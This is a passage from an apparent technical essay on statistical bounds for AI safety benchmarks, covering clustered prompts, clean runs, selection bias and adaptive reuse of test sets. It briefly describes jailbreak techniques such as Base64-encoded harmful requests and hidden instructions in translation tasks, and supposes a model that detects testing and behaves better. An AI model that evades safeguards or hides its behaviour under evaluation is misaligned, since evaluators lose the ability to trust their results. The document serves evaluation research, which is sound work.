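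Survey statisticians officially use a version of the shortcut. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) proposes modifying the exact binomial interval for surveys with complex samples. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to the main US health examination survey, gives the formula, which replaces the sample size with an adjusted effective sample size.

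That method fails when there are no events, because the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell analysts to use the actual sample size in this case and flag the estimate for review. A benchmark builder who followed this rule would report the bound for independent prompts and leave a reviewer to judge the effect of clustering.

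### A clean run contains no information about ρ

In a clean run, scores don't vary between templates or within them, so the usual estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero. A clean run can be just as probable with a very low failure rate and independent variants as with a higher failure rate and strongly correlated variants, so we can't tell from the results which is the case.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies this problem in safety-critical software. In its model, each test result may depend on the one before. If the dependence is total, every result matches the first, so a run of any length has no failures with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that a single test fails.

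They consider an assessor who gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests and another 5% to negative dependence. The target is at most one failure in 10,000 demands, the figure for part of the safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. They calculate the lowest confidence the assessor could have in the target across all beliefs consistent with these doubts. That confidence rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. This is because a failure rate just above the target, combined with total dependence, can explain a failure-free run of any length, while every other explanation becomes less likely as the run grows.

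The fall to zero results from choosing the least favourable beliefs. An assessor who thought total dependence no more likely for unsafe software than for safe software would end up about as confident as before testing, though more tests of the same kind still would not help.

Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers software that might have no faults. If the assessor initially assigns a 70% probability to this and a 5% probability to the tests being positively dependent, the minimum confidence rises towards about 93% as tests pass without failure, but never goes higher. Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can eventually lead to more confidence than none. Under total dependence, the software would either pass every test or fail every test, so a mixture of passes and failures rules it out. A long series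 of later successes can then bring confidence close to certainty.

The 5.6% bound still holds when prompts within a template are correlated, because the 52 templates remain independent. It would not hold if something affected every template at once, such as a judge that misses one kind of harm, or a model that detects it is being tested and behaves better throughout.

Even a small doubt about ρ matters if the testers want high confidence. Suppose they give a 95% probability to ρ = 0.1 and a 5% probability to full correlation within templates (ρ = 1). Averaging the chance of a clean run over the two cases raises the 95% bound only from 0.82% to 1.04%, but it raises the 99% bound from 1.3% to about 3%.

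The value of ρ therefore has to come from outside the run. An evaluator can estimate it from other models that failed on some of the same prompts, or from an earlier version of the same model. Neither source is fully reliable, since ρ varied tenfold between the AI systems that Qiu studied on SWE-bench Verified, and safety training may have removed the failures on exactly those templates where the earlier version always failed. The remaining option is to assume an upper limit for ρ.

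*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all available outside information when no events have occurred, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is sound advice for someone making their own decision. A developer with a stake in the answer could also state how large ρ would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example with 52 templates, the claim that the error rate is below 1% holds under the beta-binomial model if ρ is at most about 0.17. Readers can then judge whether a ρ that low is plausible.

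### Several responses to one prompt

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tests four models on about 225 prompts, with up to 100 responses to each. The repetition exposes prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three responses, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 100.

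Broadwater treats responses as independent trials when the prompt, model and temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) are fixed. That assumption doesn't hold when estimating the failure rate on new prompts. If a model gave 22,500 safe responses to 225 prompts, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.013% if all the responses were independent, and 1.3% if responses to the same prompt always agreed.

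The same ambiguity affects Kaur's example of 4 failures in 328 prompts, which comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. A failure means the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The confidence interval for this result therefore applies to prompts, not to the individual responses that users receive.

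If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the responses were clearly correlated. Under the same rule, the share of failing prompts would also tend to rise if the testers sampled more responses per prompt, so it isn't comparable with a figure based on one response per prompt.

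### An adaptive campaign is one trial

In an adaptive campaign, a person or program reads each reply before deciding what to send next. Kaur counts 100 prompts sent like this by one expert as a single trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. The prompts also share the tester's skill and choice of approach. To get a second independent trial, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt.

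Suppose that none of the expert's 100 prompts produces a harmful answer. If the prompts are counted as independent trials, the upper bound on their success rate is 3%, at 95% confidence. But if the whole campaign is a single trial, we can conclude only that such campaigns succeed at most 95% of the time, at the same confidence level. Ten independent campaigns without a success would lower that bound to 26%.

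An unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models and rarely against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. When comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 independent prompts with no failures to do the same. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one would divide the odds by only 1.5, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a red-teaming method informative.

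Testers can measure the first of these success rates on a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. The second is harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable. If a model notices the test and hides its behaviour, an unsuccessful campaign would be less informative than testers would infer from either rate.

### What testers should report

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean runs, which testers would complete for each model and harm category. They would state what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of responses per prompt. They would also report ρ and the effective sample size, along with two upper bounds. One is the exact binomial bound for the actual number of trials, and the other comes from a model that accounts for clustering. The template rules out the shortcut. Other entries cover the likelihood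 ratio, the threshold τ, and the campaign's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. In nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none with the information needed to account for dependence.

The reporting template lets testers either estimate ρ from the run or give an upper limit for it, but after a run with no failures they can only give an upper limit. It also has no entries for the number of prompt templates or the number of variants of each. Adding these would let readers who doubt the stated ρ calculate the bound with their own value.

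## What goes wrong when templates are few or their labels are missing?

A tester who knows which prompts share a template can calculate a clustered standard error, but the estimate is usually too small when there are few templates. Statisticians have several corrections, but most become unreliable when failures are rare. If the template labels are missing, the tester has to guess the clusters, usually by grouping prompts with similar wording. Similar wording is weak evidence that a model will fail on those prompts together.

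### Why few clusters give narrow intervals

The clustered standard error measures how far each template's results lie from the observed error rate, p̂. But p̂ is the average of those same results, so it lies closer to them than the population error rate does. With J templates of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (J − 1)/J of the true variance. The shortfall is 2% for 50 templates and 20% for five.

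The standard error also varies from one draw of templates to the next, and using the usual multiplier of 1.96 ignores this variation. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) warned economists in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that standard tests can reject true hypotheses too often when there are between five and thirty clusters.

Rare failures make the problem worse. If all the failures come from a few bad templates, a benchmark that happens to omit those templates has a low error rate and a low standard error. The interval is then narrowest when p̂ is too low.

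The table shows how often the interval p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors contains the population error rate. In the third column, the template averages follow a normal distribution. In the fourth, the model fails on every variant of 5% of templates and on no other prompts.

| Templates | Multiplier from the t-distribution | Coverage, normal averages | Coverage, all-or-nothing templates |
|---|---|---|---|
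| 5 | 2.78 | 85% | 23% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93% | 64% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 94% | 92% |

With ten all-or-nothing templates, the model has a 60% chance of passing every prompt. If it passes them all, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0.

### Correcting the standard error

The simplest correction multiplies the standard error by √(J/(J − 1)) and replaces 1.96 with the value from Student's t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, shown in the second column. If the templates are equal in size and their averages are normal, this gives exactly 95% coverage. For all-or-nothing templates, coverage stays at 23%, 40%, 64% and 92%, because the estimated standard error is zero when every template gives the same result, and multiplying it leaves it at zero.

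Templates of unequal size need a separate adjustment for each one. Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed the standard version, now called CR2, in 2002. Let Tⱼ be the sum of the differences between template j's scores and p̂. For an error rate, CR2 gives

SE = (1/n) · √( Σⱼ Tⱼ² / (1 − mⱼ/n) ).

CR2 makes the estimated variance correct on average if the items are independent, and it matches the simpler correction if all templates are the same size. Analysts usually combine it with a formula that lowers the degrees of freedom when a few clusters dominate. In a benchmark with 49 templates of 10 variants each and one template of 510, the degrees of freedom fall from 49 to about 3.7, which raises the multiplier to about 2.9. If the variants of a template always agree in that benchmark, the ordinary clustered variance averages 26% of the true variance, and CR2 raises it only to 51%.

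The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues introduced, replaces the t-distribution with one built from the data. To test whether the population error rate could be p₀, the tester first subtracts p₀ from every score and divides the average difference by its clustered standard error. The tester then flips a coin for each template, reverses the signs of all that template's differences if the coin lands tails, and recalculates the ratio. After thousands of repetitions, p₀ stays in the 95% interval unless the original ratio is larger in absolute value than 95% of the recalculated ratios.

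This method doesn't require template averages to be normally distributed, but with few templates it assumes that an average is as likely to lie a given distance above the population rate as below it. That assumption is badly wrong if most templates never fail and a few always do. If a run on six or more templates has no failures, the bootstrap interval shrinks to the point 0. With five templates, there are only 32 patterns of signs, and two of them reproduce the size of the original ratio. Because 2/32 exceeds 5%, the method can never reject any p₀ at the 5% level, so the interval runs from 0 to 1.

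Hoeffding's inequality on template averages needs neither normality nor symmetry, but with ten templates its margin is 0.43.

### Modelling the templates instead

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution that all the templates share. The analyst chooses priors for the mean and spread of that distribution, then updates them with the results using Bayes' rule. This produces a 95% credible interval, which contains the population error rate with 95% probability if the model and priors are right. The interval doesn't shrink to a point even when the evaluation finds no failures.

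Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such a model in a simulation (CLT stands for the central limit theorem). They generated clustered results in four steps:

d ~ Gamma(1, 1), θ ~ Beta(1, 1), θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), yᵢₜ ~ Bernoulli(θₜ).

Here θ is a model's overall success rate, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. θₜ is its success rate on cluster t, yᵢₜ is its result on question i of that cluster, and d controls how similar the clusters are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6.

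The simulation used 100 values of the true rate θ and created 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. It compared normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without allowing for clusters, and two binomial intervals that ignore clusters. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every size. Intervals based on the ordinary clustered standard error missed the true rate too often on small datasets. In a separate simulation without clusters, the 95% normal interval still covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

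The Bayesian interval's success is limited evidence for the method, because the data came from the same model and priors that the method then fitted. A 95% credible interval must then contain the true value in 95% of datasets, whatever the sample size. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for θ, as well as fixed values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and coverage stayed close to its target. But in all these tests the cluster rates followed a beta distribution, with d drawn from the same prior. The comparison also left out CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap. It therefore shows that uncorrected intervals fail on small clustered datasets, but not that the Bayesian interval is better than the corrected ones.

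The prior on d also assumes strong clustering. It puts 90% probability on ρ above 0.3 and practically rules out 0.034, the median that Qiu found within repositories on SWE-bench Verified. The published code draws only 10,000 values of d from this prior, so the lowest ρ it can use is typically about 0.1. The interval would therefore be too wide on a weakly clustered benchmark.

When a run has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. For 50 templates with 20 variants each, this model puts the 95% upper limit at about 3.4%. Another published prior for the same quantity, with an average d ten times as high, would put it at about 2.0%.

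### HiBayES and its priors

That second prior comes from HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated attempts grouped into items, items into subdomains, and subdomains into domains. Its models estimate all the levels together and use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of similar groups. Partial pooling is most useful when a group has fewer than about 20 results.

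In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. An average over all items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead estimates overall performance as midway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

Another example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Agents tended to either pass or fail every attempt at a given task, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model.

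Priors need the most care when clusters are few. In the example with coding and reasoning, the prior for the standard deviation between domains gives a 95% probability to values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the gap between the domains is about 1.8. The narrow prior did little harm to the domain estimates because each one rests on more than a thousand items. But if a tester put the same prior on the spread between templates, it would give a 95% probability to ρ below 0.002 for a model that fails on 5% of prompts. Ten templates with a handful of failures might not provide enough data to correct the prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting the model, which would expose a prior this narrow.

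They also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With few templates, this rule can easily mislead, because an interval may be wide enough to contain the other simply because the tester has so little information.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models built in HiBayES with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability does not necessarily make the estimate more accurate, since a strong prior also stabilises an estimate.

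NIST, the US standards agency, reached a more guarded conclusion in its report AI 800-3. The report examined generalised linear mixed models, which include most hierarchical models. When well specified, these models give accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently. They require more assumptions about the benchmark, but they also let testers check some of those assumptions.

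### Template or author?

When variants are grouped by template and templates by author, the general rule is to cluster at the level where the builders drew their sources independently. If they recruited authors at random and each author wrote several templates, the clusters are the authors. Clustering by author allows for any correlation between one author's templates and between the variants of a template, so templates need no separate correction.

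Clustering at a higher level, such as by author instead of by template, leaves fewer clusters. In the earlier example with five authors, the correlation is 0.3 within a template and 0.02 between templates by the same person. For a model that fails on 5% of prompts, clustering by template gives a typical margin of 3.6 percentage points. This is too small because it ignores the correlation between templates by the same author, and if the error rate is roughly normal, the 95% interval covers the true rate only about 90% of the time. Clustering by author, with the multiplier for five clusters, gives a typical margin of 6.1 points. If the true variance were known, a margin of 4.3 points would be enough.

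A hierarchical model can include both levels, but it would have to estimate the spread between authors from five people, so the prior would largely determine the answer.

The right level of clustering also depends on the claim. If a company always uses the same five authors and wants to predict how a model will do on their next batch of prompts, the authors are fixed and the templates are the clusters. AILuminate's prompts came from three suppliers. If the suppliers are the clusters, the multiplier is 4.3, so the results are weak evidence about prompts from a fourth supplier, though they may be strong evidence about new prompts from those three.

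### Guessing the clusters from the wording

Many published benchmarks don't record which prompts share a template. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from the text. They use a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

They first checked whether the embeddings form clumps, using the Hopkins statistic. This compares two sets of distances. One is the distance u from each of several random points to the nearest prompt, and the other is the distance w from each of several randomly chosen prompts to its nearest neighbour. The statistic is

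H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

The clustering score is about 0.5 if the prompts are scattered evenly and approaches 1 if they form tight clumps. The 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks scored from 0.61, for the copyright prompts in HarmBench, to 0.90, for the world history questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. HarmBench's standard requests scored 0.63 and GSM8K 0.71. Four sets from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

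A high Hopkins statistic doesn't show that prompts are dependent. If real users ask mostly about a few topics, independent draws from their requests will also form clumps. High values are also easy to get because the statistic compares prompts with evenly scattered points, and meaningful text never fills the embedding space evenly.

Llewellyn and colleagues then built a Bayesian model that treats the number of clusters, S, as unknown. For each possible S, a standard algorithm divides the prompts into S clusters with similar embeddings. Prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. The model gives more weight to values of S that explain the test results well. Its overall score is the unweighted average of the cluster rates.

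They tested the method on the four Garak sets, which contain 36 to 64 prompts each. The prompts are meant to make a model print terminal control codes, abandon an endless repetition, follow an instruction hidden in a translation task, or write code that uses non-existent JavaScript packages. Two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered every prompt 25 times. Compared with methods that ignore similarity, the new method reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. It also assigned the held-out results a much higher probability, raising the log probability by about 20 to 450. A simpler embedding based on word frequencies worked about as well in most cases.

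These tests measure prediction within known clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues labelled the true clusters by hand and spread each one across the training and test data. The held-out prompts therefore resemble the training prompts, as new variants of known templates do.

The same limitation explains why, oddly, the corrected intervals for terminal control codes are much narrower than the uncorrected ones. The table gives the attack success rates with their intervals.

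| Clusters | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None: every prompt separate | 31% (22–40%) | 21% (13–28%) |
| From the embeddings | 26% (24–28%) | 24% (24–24%) |
| From human labels | 20% (20–20%) | 23% (23–24%) |

Recognising that prompts are related should make a tester less certain about new kinds of attack. But these intervals shrink, because they treat the clusters in the benchmark as the complete set and leave out the error from sampling those clusters rather than others. They therefore describe p̄, the rate for the clusters in the benchmark, not p.

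The choice of clusters changes which model looks safer. Mamba appears more vulnerable when every prompt counts separately, but less vulnerable when the human-labelled groups count equally. Equal weights make sense if each group stands for one kind of attack and all kinds matter equally, but not if the number of prompts reflects how common an attack is. On this set, predictions based on the human labels were slightly worse than those based on the learned clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues take this as a sign that rigid groups may not suit prompts whose independence is unclear.

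### Is the benchmark really 5.6 times smaller?

Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that current methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.6. They calculate this factor by dividing the number of prompts by the number of inferred clusters, which counts each cluster as one item. That count is right only if prompts in the same cluster always get the same score. For 60 prompts in 12 clusters of five, with one response per prompt, this method gives a factor of 5. If the within-cluster correlation ρ is 0.3, the 60 prompts are equivalent to about 27 independent prompts, and the factor is 2.2.

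The prior also contributes to the result because, before any test results are used, it puts the number of clusters at about half the number of prompts, which already implies a factor of about 2. Llewellyn and colleagues found that their performance estimates changed little under other diffuse priors. However, their program only tests cluster counts drawn from the prior. With 64 prompts and 10,000 draws, it would rarely test a count below 12, so it would be very unlikely to estimate a factor much above 5.

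Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the verdict, so the assumption of one success rate per cluster is doubtful for safety tests. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest a future extension that lets rates vary within a cluster. The uniform prior on each rate is also a problem when failures are rare. If a cluster contains two prompts and the model gives one safe answer to each, the estimated failure rate for that cluster is 25%. With 25 safe answers to each prompt, the estimate is 2%, so the prior distorted the Garak results less than it would distort those of a benchmark with one response per prompt.

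### Similar wording and shared failure

The method also assumes that prompts with similar text fail together. Two invented examples show how this can go wrong in both directions.

Suppose a test has 50 prompts that each begin "write JavaScript code to" and then name a different task. The prompts are nearly identical, so clustering by embedding is likely to group many of them together. But whether the model names a nonexistent package may depend on whether it has learned of a real one for that task, which can vary independently across tasks. Treating these prompts as one cluster would then greatly understate the benchmark's effective sample size.

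Suppose 50 harmful requests on unrelated subjects are written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The strings have little in common, and an embedding model that can't decode them may scatter them at random. Yet the tested model may answer all 50 if its safeguards don't recognise Base64. Treating these prompts as separate items would make the interval much too narrow. This second mistake is more dangerous in a safety test because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

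Economists have studied when it is valid to learn clusters from a measure of distance. In *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters*, Cao, Hansen and colleagues (2018) consider data that have no natural groups but in which nearby observations are related, such as observations from different places. They divide the observations into compact clusters, choosing the number by simulating how well each option would perform. They then compare estimates from the separate clusters, using either a t-test or a sign-flipping test much like the wild cluster bootstrap.

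They prove that these tests are valid in large samples, but only if dependence fades as distance grows. The Base64 prompts violate this condition because they can be far apart and still fail together. The proof also requires observations to be spread fairly regularly, and excludes cases where most are concentrated in a small region and the rest are widely scattered. A benchmark with one heavily expanded template and many single prompts could have this pattern. The theorems don't cover ordinary clustered standard errors, so a tester who puts learned clusters into that formula can't rely on this result.

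A tester can check part of the assumption by estimating ρ within the learned clusters from the model's results. If there are enough failures to estimate ρ, a value near zero suggests that similar wording matters little for that model. The check can't detect prompts that fail together but are in different clusters. To find those, the tester needs the builders' records of how they wrote the prompts.

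## What if the templates were not drawn at random, or have been used before?

Every correction for dependence between prompts assumes that the templates are a random sample. But builders usually write the templates that occur to them, or keep the ones that work, and even complete records of which prompts share a template don't make the sample random. Developers may also have tested earlier models on the same templates, or trained on them. A margin of error can then be correct for one claim about a model but wrong for the claim the testers want to make.

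### Three claims from one score

Suppose a model fails on 5% of the 1,000 prompts in the artificial benchmark. A tester could use this result to make a claim about these exact prompts, about new templates from the same builders, or about harmful requests from real users. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) calls performance on the exact items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar items "generalized accuracy". Applying the result to real users' requests in deployment is a further step beyond generalized accuracy.

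| Claim about | Sources of error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | Randomness in the model's answers | 0.9 points |
| New templates from the same builders | Answers, variants and choice of templates | 3.5 points |
| Harmful requests in deployment | All of these, plus an unknown difference between benchmark and users | None from the test alone |

The margins use the normal approximation and assume ρ = 0.3, one answer per prompt, and a correlation of 0.6 between two answers to the same prompt. The i.i.d. formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, which is too wide for the exact prompts and too narrow for new templates.

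NIST gives a partial example with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error gave intervals that were wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, but valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set of questions) if the benchmark questions are independent draws from that set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set.

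### The benchmark as a complete list

A tester can reasonably limit the claim to the exact prompts in the benchmark, because nobody drew them from the infinite population that Miller assumes. If the benchmark is a complete list of what the tester cares about, the choice of prompts adds no error. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt then has an exact failure rate, and for other models the tester can reduce the error as far as necessary by repeating the prompts.

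This view suits a developer who runs 50 known jailbreak templates on each new version of a model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. It also suits a contract or regulation that names the prompts a model must refuse. It doesn't suit a decision about whether to release a model, because users can write prompts that aren't on the list. Anyone who leaves out the error bar because the list is complete has no basis for applying the score beyond that list.

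Economists have debated a similar question about survey data. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, point out that researchers often have data from every cluster of interest, such as all the US states. The standard correction assumes that the observed clusters are a small fraction of the population of clusters, so it can make the standard errors far too large.

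They also argue that, for an average, the need to correct for clustering depends on how the sample was chosen. Correlation within clusters is not itself a reason to correct, though it is commonly believed to be. In an earlier version with the same title, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of ten million people in 100 clusters and drew about 1% of them at random, which gave them people from every cluster. They estimated the effect of a treatment that helped in half of the clusters and did equal harm in the other half. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one 0.004. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the intervals based on the ordinary standard error had the right coverage, while the clustered ones were much too wide.

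The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose a company picks 1,000 prompts at random from a log of ten million. Many may share a jailbreak template, but picking one prompt doesn't make the company more likely to pick another from the same template, so Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 holds for the failure rate over the whole log. If the company instead picks 50 templates at random and then 20 prompts from each, the template-level margin of 0.19 applies, even if the correlation between variants is the same in both cases.

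A tester therefore can't decide whether to correct for clustering by estimating ρ. Abadie and colleagues show that a sample contains no information about what fraction of the population's clusters it includes, so a benchmark's builders have to provide that information. They can also make the assumption of random sampling true by writing more templates than they need and choosing at random which to use. The resulting guarantee covers only the templates they wrote, including the unused ones.

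### Prompts that survived a selection

Some benchmark builders choose prompts that have already succeeded against other models. Zhang and colleagues start Jailbreak Distillation with a large pool of candidate prompts and run them on four small open models, which they call development models. One of their methods ranks each prompt by how many development models it jailbreaks, then fills the benchmark with the highest-ranked prompts, breaking ties at random.

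On models that had no part in the selection, the chosen prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool on the same models. The difference of almost 29 points therefore comes from the selection. It is larger than the 19-point margin for 50 random templates, and no formula based on the number of templates accounts for it.

The size of the bias depends on how far success against the development models predicts failure of the tested model. If the builders keep prompt x with probability w(x), and f(x) is the tested model's score on it, the expected error rate on a kept prompt is

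E[w·f] / E[w] = p + Cov(w, f) / E[w],

where p is the error rate on the whole pool. Suppose that a development model and the tested model each fail on every variant of 5% of templates, and that their results have a correlation of 0.5 across templates. If the builders keep only templates that defeat the development model, the tested model's expected error rate is 52.5% instead of 5%. Adding more templates selected in the same way gives a narrower interval around 52.5%.

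Reweighting the results can correct for selection if every prompt had a known, nonzero chance of being in the benchmark. It can't correct for a cutoff, because the prompts below it had no chance of being included. The builders would also have to test a random sample of the pool, as Zhang and colleagues did for comparison.

Selection can also leave fewer independent sources. The top-ranked prompts covered 77.5% of the 200 harmful goals, compared with 95% for the random selection. They were also worse for telling models apart, since 71.1% of model pairs had confidence intervals that didn't overlap, down from 86.7% with the random selection. A method that picks the best remaining prompt for each goal in turn covered every goal, with a success rate of 73.3%.

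A selected benchmark is still an efficient way to find weaknesses. It also gives every model the same difficult test, except for the models used in the selection, because the builders chose prompts that defeated them. Selected prompts may even resemble real attacks more closely than random ones do, since attackers also keep what works. But the 81.8% is a success rate for prompts that passed this filter, so it doesn't estimate how often a user's harmful request would succeed.

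### From benchmark prompts to real users

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured the similarity of prompts by their words and by their embeddings. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, but about 0.06 to the user queries.

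Kaur also calculated distances between whole collections. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of prompts, so using both doesn't represent deployment.

The user queries represent ordinary use, and Kaur says the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. An adversarial benchmark could be very different from ordinary traffic and still resemble attack traffic, as its builders intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

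Ordinary queries are presumably mostly harmless, so a set of harmful requests should look different from them. If a model can fail only on harmful requests, its failure rate over all traffic is the share of harmful requests multiplied by its failure rate on them. With one harmful request in 1,000 and a failure rate of 5% on those, one request in 20,000 gets an unsafe answer. For this calculation, the benchmark has to represent the harmful requests in the traffic but doesn't have to resemble the harmless ones.

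Without an assumption that links the benchmark to deployment, a run with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur proves this with a model that fails only on a kind of prompt that is very rare in the benchmark's distribution but very common in deployment. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request in English and answer every one in another language. It would pass an all-English benchmark of any size but fail on nearly every harmful request in a country where users write in the other language.

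To link benchmark results to real use, a tester could assume that no kind of harmful request is more than B times as common among users' harmful requests as in the benchmark's distribution. The failure rate on users' harmful requests is then at most B times the benchmark's population error rate. With B = 10, the upper bound after a run with no failures on 520 independent prompts rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. If the prompts come from 52 templates whose variants may always agree, the bound rises from 5.6% to 56%. The tester would also have to justify the value of B, and similarity scores between texts don't provide one.

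### Testing many models on the same templates

Reusing templates causes problems even when they are a random sample. If developers fix 100 models in advance and test them all on the same 50 templates, the union bound widens the Hoeffding margin from 0.19 to √(ln(200/0.05)/100), or about 0.29. Even this wider margin no longer holds if they choose some of the models after seeing the scores of others.

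The union bound has to cover every model that the developers might have tested. If they look at each score before choosing the next model, every possible score could lead to a different choice, and with 1,000 prompts there are 1,001 possible scores. After k rounds, about 1,001^(k−1) models could have been tested. With 50 templates, the margin that covers all these models is 0.56 after five rounds and more than 1 after fifteen. With 1,000 independent prompts, it is 0.13 and 0.22 respectively.

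These margins allow for the worst case, but a simple procedure can come close to it without access to any of the prompts. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see only their scores. In a version for safety tests, a developer takes a model that answers every harmful request and puts it behind a filter that blocks a random half of all possible templates, so the true failure rate is 50%. The developer submits 100 such filters, receives a failure rate for each, and keeps the filters that scored below 50%. The final filter blocks a template if most of the kept filters block it.

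On the benchmark's 50 templates, the final filter has an average failure rate of about 20%. On new templates its rate is still 50%, because the kept filters have nothing useful in common there. This 30-point gap exceeds the 29-point margin for models fixed in advance, although only one filter depended on earlier scores. If the benchmark had 1,000 independent prompts and each filter blocked a random half of all prompts, the same procedure would lower the observed rate only to about 43%. In general, the gap that k submissions can produce grows in proportion to √(k/n) until the gap becomes large, and n must be the number of templates if the filters treat variants of a template alike.

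Withholding the prompts therefore isn't enough if developers can request scores repeatedly. One solution is Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount, the step size, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This hides small chance improvements, so a developer can't combine them. The error of the best reported score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than √(k/n) does. But the guarantee is still weak when there are few templates. For 100 submissions and the most favourable step size, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a 95% margin of about 0.33 with 1,000 independent prompts and 0.95 with 50 templates.

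Another solution is to add random noise to each score. The study of such methods began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn that repeated use of a held-out test set can easily lead to overfitting, and propose a reusable test set based on differential privacy. Differential privacy requires that changing any one item has little effect on the probability of any answer. With 20 variants per template, the noise needed to hide a whole template would be 20 times as large as the noise needed to hide one prompt.

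Dependence also reduces how many questions can be answered accurately from a test set by adding noise to the answers. With n independent items, efficient methods can accurately answer about n² questions that an analyst chooses one after another. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, prove that if items may be dependent, methods that add noise from a fixed distribution can accurately answer no more than about n. The limit holds even if the analyst may ask only questions that, if fixed in advance, would have an observed average as close to the truth as with independent items.

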